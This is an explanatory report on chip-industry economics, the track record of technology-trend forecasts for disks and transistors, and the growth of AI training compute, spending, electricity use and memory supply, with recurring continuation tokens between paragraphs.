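TSMC's quarterly figures add up to sales of about $176 billion for 2026, so a $25 billion factory now costs it about seven weeks of sales. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that cutting-edge chips brought in perhaps 30 percent of the whole industry's $343 billion in sales in 2016, or about $100 billion. They calculated that, if the trends of the time continued, the industry could support only one leading manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as proof that the trends could not continue, and the slow growth in sales was the trend that ended.

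The longer the boom lasts, the longer it can offset rising fixed costs. If those costs keep rising by 13 percent a year, a year of 44 percent sales growth lowers them by about a fifth relative to sales. If sales growth then returned to 5 percent, the ratio of fixed costs to sales would take a little over three years to climb back. With a few more years like 2026, the industry could therefore afford new nodes well into the 2030s, even if growth then returned to normal.

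Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but does not rule out a dip before then. He also discounts customers' forecasts of their own needs, saying "all the truth together is not a truth." Each customer may sincerely expect to win a large share of the AI market, but they cannot all be right. A factory planned around such forecasts may open after demand has fallen.

Spending on factories also does not necessarily produce smaller transistors. Much of TSMC's investment goes into making more chips with existing technology, including three additional factories for its 3-nanometre node, which entered production in 2022. AI demand can probably keep new nodes coming, but nothing in TSMC's plans suggests that this demand will return density growth to its old rate.

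### The shift to specialised chips

When general-purpose processors improved quickly, designing a chip for one task was rarely worthwhile, because ordinary processors soon caught up. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a buyer would need for the savings to cover the cost of designing them and preparing production. They put this cost at about $80 million for a leading node in 2018. They compared two rates of improvement for general-purpose processors, the peak of 48 percent a year and the 8 percent a year seen from 2008 to 2013. The catch-up times below follow from these rates.

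| Advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Time to catch up | Chips needed at 8% a year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1,000,000 | 1.8 years | 81,000 | 9 years |
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 12 years | 15,000 | 60 years |

The slowdown matters most when a specialised chip has only a modest speed advantage. In that case, the number of chips needed to justify specialisation falls by more than 90 percent. Specialised chips for neural networks would probably have paid off even at the old rate of improvement. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a GPU ran one neural network at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and companies now buy AI processors by the million.

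Thompson and Spanuth expected the shift to specialised chips to hurt users who still depend on general-purpose processors. As buyers with suitable tasks switch, general-purpose processors lose the sales that paid for their improvement, and progress slows further. Databases, for example, gain little from specialised chips, and scientists with unusual calculations need too few chips to justify the cost of designing them.

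So far the loss of funding has not happened in the way they feared, because AI processors and general-purpose processors come from the same factories, and AI processors help pay for nodes that both use. According to Wei, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own have even increased demand for general-purpose processors in data centres.

But TSMC is beginning to split its nodes by market. It plans a new node every year for phones and personal computers, where buyers care about cost and accept small gains. For AI and other data-centre chips, it plans one every two years, with larger gains, power supplied from the back of the chip and a higher price. Buyers who cannot pay that price will get less of the progress that spending on AI is funding.

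## How well extrapolated trends have predicted the future

Simple extrapolation predicts the cost of most technologies fairly well a few years ahead and much less well over decades. For computer hardware, a ten-year price forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Long-range hard disk forecasts made between 2006 and 2014 were mostly too optimistic because growth in density slowed around 2010. But the growth rate Gordon Moore proposed for chips in 1975 held for about forty years.

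### Tests on 62 technologies

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means fitting the rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used this method on 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, beer and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

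They compared six rules. Under Moore's law, in the general form they used, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law ties cost to total output to date. Goddard's rule relates cost to the current year's output, to capture economies of scale. The other three combined these rules or added a one-year delay.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. Goddard's rule was worse over short periods. A rule that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules.

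The two laws were almost equally accurate because total output grew at a roughly steady rate for almost all 62 technologies, and when growth is steady, they give the same forecast. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found a similarly small difference for 51 technologies, even though they gave Wright's law the true future output, which a real forecaster would not know. They explain that total output grows so smoothly because one unusual year changes annual output a great deal but the running total only a little.

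The two laws give different predictions for hard disks after 2012, because output growth slowed sharply. In the older disk data used by Lafond and colleagues, output grew by 80 percent a year, cost fell by 45 percent a year, and each doubling of total output reduced cost by 47 percent. From 2012 to 2025, shipped capacity grew by only 12 percent a year, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi. Total output to date rose 10- to 15-fold over that period, depending on whether shipments had been growing by 40 or 80 percent a year before 2012. Given that increase, Wright's law predicts a price decline of 15 to 17 percent a year. Prices actually fell by 13 percent a year, or about 15 percent after inflation, so Wright's law was far more accurate than extending the earlier 45 percent annual decline.

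However, nobody in 2012 knew how much capacity disk makers would ship. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since buyers buy less storage when its price falls more slowly.

### Random walks and accumulating shocks

A forecast is more useful with an error range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

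y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock. The typical size of the shocks is their standard deviation K, called the volatility.

The usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost, treats each departure from the line as temporary. If a cost that normally falls by 10 percent a year stays flat for one year, the line predicts a 19 percent fall the next year to catch up. A random walk model predicts only the usual 10 percent fall from the current level, so the lost year is never made up and shocks accumulate. The random walk is more realistic for most technologies, because engineers have to start from the product they have.

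To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiply it by τ and add the result to the latest value. There are two sources of error:

- The τ future shocks each have variance K², so together they contribute K²τ.
- The average of m changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

The total error variance is therefore

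K²(τ + τ²/m).

Future shocks and uncertainty about the trend matter equally when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the trend matters more.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks are autocorrelated, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. In the extended model, each year's shock includes a fraction θ of the previous year's random disturbance. A θ of 0.63 matches the observed errors and nearly doubles the error variance of long forecasts. But the average θ estimated from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so the higher value may partly reflect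 other problems, such as changes in the trend.

### A ten-year forecast for disks and transistors

For hard disks, Farmer and Lafond found a drift of −0.58, which is a fall of 44 percent a year, and a volatility of 0.32. Their record covers 20 years and so has 19 yearly changes. Over ten years the expected change is −5.8, and e^5.8 is about 330, so the central forecast is that storage becomes 330 times cheaper. The standard deviation of the error is

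0.32 × √(10 + 100/19) = 1.25.

About 95 percent of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations of the central forecast, or 2.5 in natural log units. Since e^2.5 is about 12, the range runs from one-twelfth of the central forecast to 12 times the forecast.

| | Hard disks | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Volatility | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Yearly changes in the record | 19 | 37 |
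| Central forecast of the fall in cost | 330-fold | 150-fold |
| 95% range, independent shocks | 27- to 4,000-fold | 27- to 820-fold |
| 95% range, autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 12- to 9,400-fold | 15- to 1,500-fold |

Even the widest of these ranges would have been wrong for the years since 2012. Disk storage has been getting only four times cheaper per decade, and the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen at all for most chip designers.

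### Breaks in trend and missing technologies

These ranges failed because the model assumes a constant drift, and the drift changed. Farmer and Lafond did not model such changes, so their error estimates reflect only those that occurred in the 53 technologies. They found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

A forecaster who uses only recent data can adapt to a break faster, but a short record gives a noisier estimate of the drift. Farmer and Lafond found that more data gave better forecasts on average, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they could test properly. For disks, a model with irregular jumps would not have improved on a smooth trend. DSHR's Blog (2013) reports that a step model by Sood and colleagues predicted growth of 0.31 a year in disk density, compared with 0.28 for their version of Kryder's law. Disk density has grown at less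 than a third of either rate since 2012.

The selection of technologies probably also makes progress look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They chose which to exclude using the complete records, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stop improving. Their data came from a literature search, and people are more likely to collect and publish figures for technologies that succeed. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book and end there, so they cannot show any later slowdown. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but that check cannot detect a bias that all the technologies share.

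### Forecasts for hard disks

Mark Kryder's own forecasts show how errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead. In *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (2006), Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer, expected density to grow by 40 percent a year, reaching 500 billion bits per square inch in 2010, 2 trillion in 2014 and 14 trillion in 2020. The 2010 forecast was sound. The disk supplier Fuji Electric had predicted the same density for 2009, and its *Magnetic Recording Media* (2011) reports that density developed as predicted. Kryder's 2014 forecast was more than twice the actual density, and his 2020 forecast was about ten times too high.

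Three years later, Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, compared disks with possible replacements. They again assumed growth of 40 percent a year, and projected that in 2020 a small two-disk drive would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte. (A news article about the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB", which would make the price just under $3 per terabyte.) Disks still averaged about $15 per terabyte in 2025. If prices fell by 13 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, the 2020 average was about $30, or 30 times the projection.

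Most of this error came from density. Growth of 40 percent a year from 2009 to 2020 would have multiplied density by 40, but it only about tripled. Kryder's 2006 price forecast was much more accurate. He expected a data-centre drive of 10 to 20 TB to cost $300 in 2020, or $15 to $30 per terabyte. Makers reached such capacities by using larger disks and more of them, without achieving the 14 trillion bits per square inch he had forecast.

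Forecasters made similar mistakes even after growth had slowed. In 2012 the research firm IHS expected hard drive densities of up to 1.8 trillion bits per square inch by 2016 (Advanced Television, *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016*). In 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, an industry group, published a roadmap to 10 trillion bits per square inch and 100 TB drives by 2025 (AIwire, *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25*, 2014).

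| Forecast | Years ahead | Predicted | Actual | Too optimistic by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder, density in 2010 | 4 | 500 | about 500 or more | none |
| IHS, density in 2016 | 4 | 1,800 | about 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Kryder, density in 2014 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 | 2.3 |
| Industry roadmap, density in 2025 | 11 | 10,000 | 2,130 | 4.7 |
| Kryder and Kim, price per TB in 2020 | 11 | $1 | about $30 | 30 |
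| Kryder, density in 2020 | 14 | 14,000 | about 1,400 | 10 |

Densities are in billions of bits per square inch, and the actual figures for 2016 and 2020 are calculated from the average growth since 2012. The same slowdown caused all of these misses, so they are not independent failures.

The 2014 roadmap is the hardest to excuse. It gave a growth rate of 30 percent a year, although going from 860 billion bits to 10 trillion in eleven years takes only 25 percent. The storage consultant Tom Coughlin estimated at the time that density was growing by about 15 percent a year. Extending that rate to 2025 would have given 4 trillion bits, which is nearly twice the actual figure but much closer than the roadmap's. The consortium was counting on heat-assisted recording to gain ground by 2017 and patterned disks to follow early in the 2020s. Seagate began shipping heat-assisted drives in quantity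 only in 2025, and nobody sells patterned disks.

After the 2011 floods in Thailand, many people thought that disk prices would soon be falling by 30 to 40 percent a year again, according to DSHR's Blog (2013). David Rosenthal disagreed, and DSHR's Blog (2017) shows that the slowdown had begun in 2010, before the floods. By 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost if the old trend had continued. Rosenthal and his colleagues projected later prices using annual declines of 10 and 20 percent. The actual decline from 2012 to 2025 averaged 13 percent a year.

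Predictions that a trend will end can also be wrong. In 2017, the storage company Backblaze said the fall in disk prices was practically over, at 3 cents per gigabyte. Five years later it was paying 1.4 cents, and it acknowledged in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, "We were wrong." Backblaze then forecast a street price of 1 cent by mid-2025, but the industry average that year was 1.5 cents.

Forecasts based on physical limits had mixed results. Kryder and Kim were right that disks would still be cheaper than any rival in 2020, but they also expected flash to stop shrinking before then. In *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash*, Fontana, Decad and Hetzler (2012) predicted that tape density would probably grow faster than disk or flash density, because flash cells and patterned disk bits were approaching the smallest size that could be printed. Tape density did grow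 faster than disk density, but flash density grew fastest once makers stacked the cells in layers.

Storage roadmaps are still optimistic, at least for disks and flash. Lauhoff (2025) compared the annual growth they project with the growth in products since 2012, and found 15 percent projected against 8 percent achieved for disks, 43 against 33 for flash, and 28 against 27 for tape.

### The chip industry's roadmaps

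American chip makers began publishing joint roadmaps in 1992, each looking 15 years ahead, and the effort later became international (ITRS, 2001). These roadmaps did well on density. Kahng (2002) lists projections in which half-pitch, half the distance at which lines repeat in a memory chip, falls from 130 nanometres in 2002 to 35 in 2014. If the area of a circuit shrinks with the square of that length, density grows 14-fold, doubling every 38 months. The density of Intel's processors grew faster over those years, doubling about every 31 months.

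The roadmaps did much worse on clock speed, except in the short term. The 1999 edition predicted 2.1-gigahertz processors in 2001, and manufacturers were reaching that speed on schedule, according to Design & Reuse. But the 10-gigahertz processors projected for later never arrived. Between 2001 and 2013, the roadmap committees cut the projected growth in clock speed from 41 percent a year to 4 percent. They were also slow to recognise the cause. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* finds that the roadmaps did not list power limits among the reasons for slower growth until 2007, three years after Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor.

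Projections of physical size also failed. A table in *International Technology Roadmaps* shows processor chips growing to 1,250 square millimetres and wafers to as much as 400 millimetres across. Nvidia's largest chips have stayed near 830 square millimetres, and factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

### Moore's forecast of 1975

Moore (1975) proposed a two-year doubling, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) finds that chips kept to about that pace over the following 40 years. Moore's more specific forecast, several million components on a chip within ten years, was somewhat optimistic. Intel's processors did not reach one million transistors until 1989, although memory chips came closer to the forecast in the mid-1980s.

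Moore could not have expected such accuracy from 16 years of data, according to the random-walk formula. If transistor counts were as volatile as transistor prices, the 95 percent range for a 40-year forecast would run from about 1/290 of the predicted value to 290 times it, even without autocorrelation. Part of the success was therefore luck, and part came from companies adopting the forecast as a target. People also remember this forecast because it held, whereas Moore had to revise his first one after ten years, as Mollick points out.

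Moore lowered the rate because he saw that one source of past growth, cleverer layouts, was nearly used up. Had he kept the old rate, his projection for 1985 would have been 32 times as high as one based on doubling every two years.

### How far ahead a trend deserves trust

Farmer and Lafond's disk data roughly indicate how wide the error range should be at different forecast horizons. The figures below account for autocorrelation.

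| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in price | 95% range: multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8-fold | 1.9 |
| 5 | 18-fold | 8 |
| 10 | 330-fold | 28 |
| 20 | 110,000-fold | 260 |

At eleven years, the factor is 36, which would have given Kryder and Kim's forecast of $1 per terabyte a range of about $0.03 to $36. That range just includes the actual price of about $30, but it is too wide to use for planning a data centre.

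Slower technologies allow narrower ranges. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|.

For a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year, K is about 0.1. With the same length of record, its ten-year range is a factor of 2.7 in each direction, compared with 28 for disks.

For hardware, about five years is a reasonable limit for relying on a trend alone. Products that will ship within that time usually already exist in a laboratory, because TSMC and Seagate both take about five years or more to bring new technology to market. The record is consistent with this limit, as forecasts up to four years ahead were either right or wrong by less than a factor of two. In another short-range test, described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts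 from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within their error range.

Over longer periods, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that the sources of past growth will last. If one is running out, as with the falling voltages that once kept chips cool, the forecast range should extend further towards slow progress. But forecasts should not lean this way for every technology. The same review describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement and trend models for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to predict smaller cost reductions than occurred.

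## How much computing and storage AI systems use

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Transistor counts that double every two years take more than four and a half years to grow fivefold. Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for most of the rest. Money, electricity and chip production all limit how long this growth can continue. Disk storage is much less of a constraint, because the text used to train a large language model would fit on two of the newest drives. The fast memory beside the processor is scarce.

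### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems, the oldest from 1952. Training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law. Then researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the doubling time fell to about six months.

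| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |

Before 2010, training compute followed Moore's law less closely than it seems to. By Nordhaus's figures, the computing a dollar bought doubled every 1.1 years after 1980, so training compute grew more slowly than a fixed budget would have allowed. The pre-2010 trend is also based on only nineteen systems over 58 years.

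The very large systems begin with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They used 10 to 100 times as much training compute as ordinary systems of their time. Sevilla and colleagues chose this group by judgement, justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold, and are not confident that it is a separate trend. Earlier studies mixed the groups and reached very different results. Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, using 15 systems. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020, because the largest system of 2020, the language model GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017.

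The change after 2010 is far too big for such choices to explain. At the old pace, training a milestone system in 2025 would have taken about 10¹⁷ operations, which one Nvidia B300 chip can do in under a minute at its top speed. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is about five billion times as many, though part of the gap comes from comparing one of the largest systems of 2025 with a trend for ordinary ones.

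### The split between better chips and more spending

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the institute updated in November 2026, has growth rates for the main quantities.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Measured since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2024 |
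| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 2023 |

Frontier models are the largest and most capable of their time. Their training compute is the money that companies spend on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Growth factors therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

ln 5 = ln(growth in spending) + ln 1.49,

or 1.61 = 1.21 + 0.40. Better performance per dollar supplies 0.40 of the 1.61, which is 25 percent. The rest requires spending to grow 3.4 times a year (5 / 1.49), close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI estimates separately. Spending here includes the cost of training for longer, because a company that keeps its chips busy on one model for twice as long pays twice as much for their use.

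At five times a year, training compute rises 10,000-fold in 5.7 years:

ln 10,000 / ln 5 = 5.7.

If spending stayed constant and only performance per dollar improved, at 49% a year, the same 10,000-fold rise would take 23 years (ln 10,000 / ln 1.49). When the rise takes 5.7 years, better chips contribute a factor of about 10 and higher spending a factor of about 1,000.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. If performance per dollar doubles only every 2.5 years, as it has by some estimates for arithmetic in an unchanged number format, the share falls to 17 percent. If it grows by 66 percent a year, the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, the share rises to 31 percent. Little of this share comes from Moore's law in the original sense, since transistors have hardly become cheaper in these years.

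The figures also cover different years. The calculation applies a rate measured since 2023 to growth since 2020, and that rate is itself an average of two very different periods. Adding up the quarterly chip sales that Epoch AI used for its estimate gives the split for each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | 39 | 120 | 196 |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
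| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| Growth in capacity sold | | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Share of growth from better chips | | 15% | 57% |

In 2024, buyers got more computing mainly by spending three times as much on chips that were only slightly better value. In 2025 they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and better chips accounted for more than half of the growth. This count includes a chip's extra speed with 4-bit numbers, so it is somewhat high for 2025. Measured in the equivalent number of H100 processors, newly installed computing capacity grew 2.7 times that year.

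Since 2024, improvements in performance per dollar have accounted for about 44 percent (0.40 / 0.92) of the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, compared with a quarter of the growth in training compute. The share is smaller for training because spending on the largest training runs has more than tripled a year, while total spending on AI chips has grown by about 70 percent a year.

### Why training compute cannot outgrow chip supply for long

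The compute that goes into a model is the product of four things:

training compute = capacity of all AI chips × the company's share of it × the share of the company's chips on that run × the length of the run.

If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, total capacity will soon grow at that rate too. For training compute to grow by a factor of five a year, the product of the last three terms (the two shares and the length of the run) must therefore double every year. But neither share can exceed 100 percent, and very long runs make little sense when chips and methods improve so quickly, because a company that starts later can overtake one that started earlier.

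An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. Together they could do about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, or a third of that if real programs reach a third of the top speed. Training Grok 4 took about 0.3 percent of this lower figure, which leaves a lot of room for larger training runs. But if that share doubled every year, it would reach about 10 percent in five years, about the share OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025.

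That estimate of OpenAI's share comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, or roughly fourfold growth each year. The five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's capacity. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI.

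An AI company uses most of its computing to serve users, run experiments, and train models that it never releases. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI.

Epoch AI illustrates how soon OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of room to grow faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Suppose they together have 20 percent of that supply and quadruple their computing every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world after 3.4 years. Their recent spending is in line with this scenario. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is nearly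 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is quadrupling every year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

Once the leading companies use most of the supply of computing power, their use can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's supply does too. With performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half the present size of the US economy. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI itself greatly sped up economic growth.

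Total computing capacity would keep growing even if spending on chips grew more slowly. When the capacity sold has been multiplying by 2.5 each year, all the chips sold so far add up to only about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If spending then stayed flat and performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, total capacity would grow by 89 percent in the first year and 70 percent in the second, before subtracting retired chips. Growth would eventually settle at 49 percent a year.

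### Spending and cash flow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to company reports added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

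Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending grew by 70 percent a year, while cash from operations grew by 23 percent. If these trends continue, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies as a group would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep up the pace.

Epoch AI's trend lines implied that spending would exceed cash coming in by early 2027 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and by the summer of 2027 at Meta. Both companies already spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall also included a fine and a build-up of chips for sale. Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*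 (Chittum, 2026).

This limits the growth of spending more than its level. All five companies are profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Google puts at six years. Lenders may well finance several more years of expansion. But even spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 would be only about 37 percent more than in 2026. If AI chips kept the same share of spending and performance per dollar rose by 49 percent, new capacity would grow about 2 times, compared with 2.5 times since 2024. If spending grew only as fast as cash from operations, new capacity would grow 1.8 times.

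The companies are limited by supply as well as money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. It expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period, growing by about 25 percent a year, after growing by 50 percent in 2025. The obstacles are mostly delays. New sites must wait for grid connections, and developers who want to generate their own power from natural gas must wait for turbines, orders for which rose by 70 percent in 2025. A site that relies on its own gas plant must also build 30 to 70 percent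 more generating capacity than it would otherwise need, to cope with breakdowns and sudden changes in load.

Ostrovsky is more optimistic. The power needed to train a frontier model has doubled every year, and if that trend continues, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's 950 terawatt-hours, which amount to an average of 108 GW across all the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work. Data centres do not always run at full power, but this explains only part of the difference. The IEA's figure is the safer guide to the next few years because it allows for the bottlenecks, whereas Ostrovsky's extends a trend.

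Ostrovsky has a good argument against treating electricity as a hard limit. Electricity costs little compared with the chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can also afford expensive ways of powering them. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. A single training run may need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate, but companies could split the run among several sites linked by optical fibre.

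More efficient chips also get more computing from the same amount of electricity. If computing per watt keeps doubling about every 1.6 years, as it has for Nvidia's data-centre processors, the IEA's figure of 25 percent annual growth in electricity is enough for AI computing to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year, which is close to the rate implied by the companies' spending plans.

Plans for individual sites also suggest that growth will slow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that capacity sooner, the doubling time will be at least ten months.

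### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI processor needs three main components: logic chips that do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of both the world's HBM supply and TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic.

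Phones and computers used most of the advanced logic, so AI companies could get more of it by outbidding other customers. They could not do this with HBM or packaging, because almost nobody else was buying them. Making more AI chips therefore required new HBM and packaging production lines.

TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by raising its capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then ran short, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Newer processors need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the previous generation's H200. By the spring of 2026, the three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold nearly all they could make, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI and the IEA expect the shortage to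 last until at least the end of 2027.

HBM made up about two thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. The four designers' components cost $52 billion that year, roughly a quarter of the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips, so HBM accounted for only about a sixth of the price. If HBM doubled in price and the designers added no extra margin, a finished processor would cost about a sixth more. AI companies' main problem is that they cannot get enough HBM at any price they would be willing to pay.

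Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck, since Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre node, which phone makers also use. So far the shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. The rate has fallen from about six times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, whose sales were not yet in the data. Meanwhile, the computing capacity of Google's shipments of its own AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

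### Falling prices for the same performance

Better hardware and more spending are not the only ways to improve AI. Developers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much this contributes to the falling cost of running language models. They collected the prices of models from April 2024 to November 2025 and the amount of text each model processed to complete a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. From these they calculated what it cost to run the benchmark on each model, and fitted

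log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × (test score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time. They transformed the scores so that a gain near 100 percent counts for more than the same gain in the middle of the range. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score.

For models that offered the best score for their price at release, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To find how much of this drop came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because sellers of these models compete closely, they cannot charge much more than the computing costs. The researchers then divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in hardware.

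| Yearly fall in cost | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Stronger competition among sellers | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounted for about 21 percent of the decline for the science questions and 15 percent for mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues seem to have slightly overstated hardware's contribution. They assume that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, but the estimate they cite is a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. Correcting this raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5 times a year. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49 percent instead brings it back to 3.1.

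The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is a rough estimate. "Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and competition, including better training data and small models that learn from the output of large ones. The 90 percent interval for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. The result also depends on counting only the models that were good value. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone should have delivered. For a third benchmark, on software engineering, the data are too sparse to show whether there was any progress.

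Estimates based on the price per word are much higher, up to 1,000-fold a year. They don't account for the number of words used per answer, which is much larger for newer models because they often write out long chains of reasoning first.

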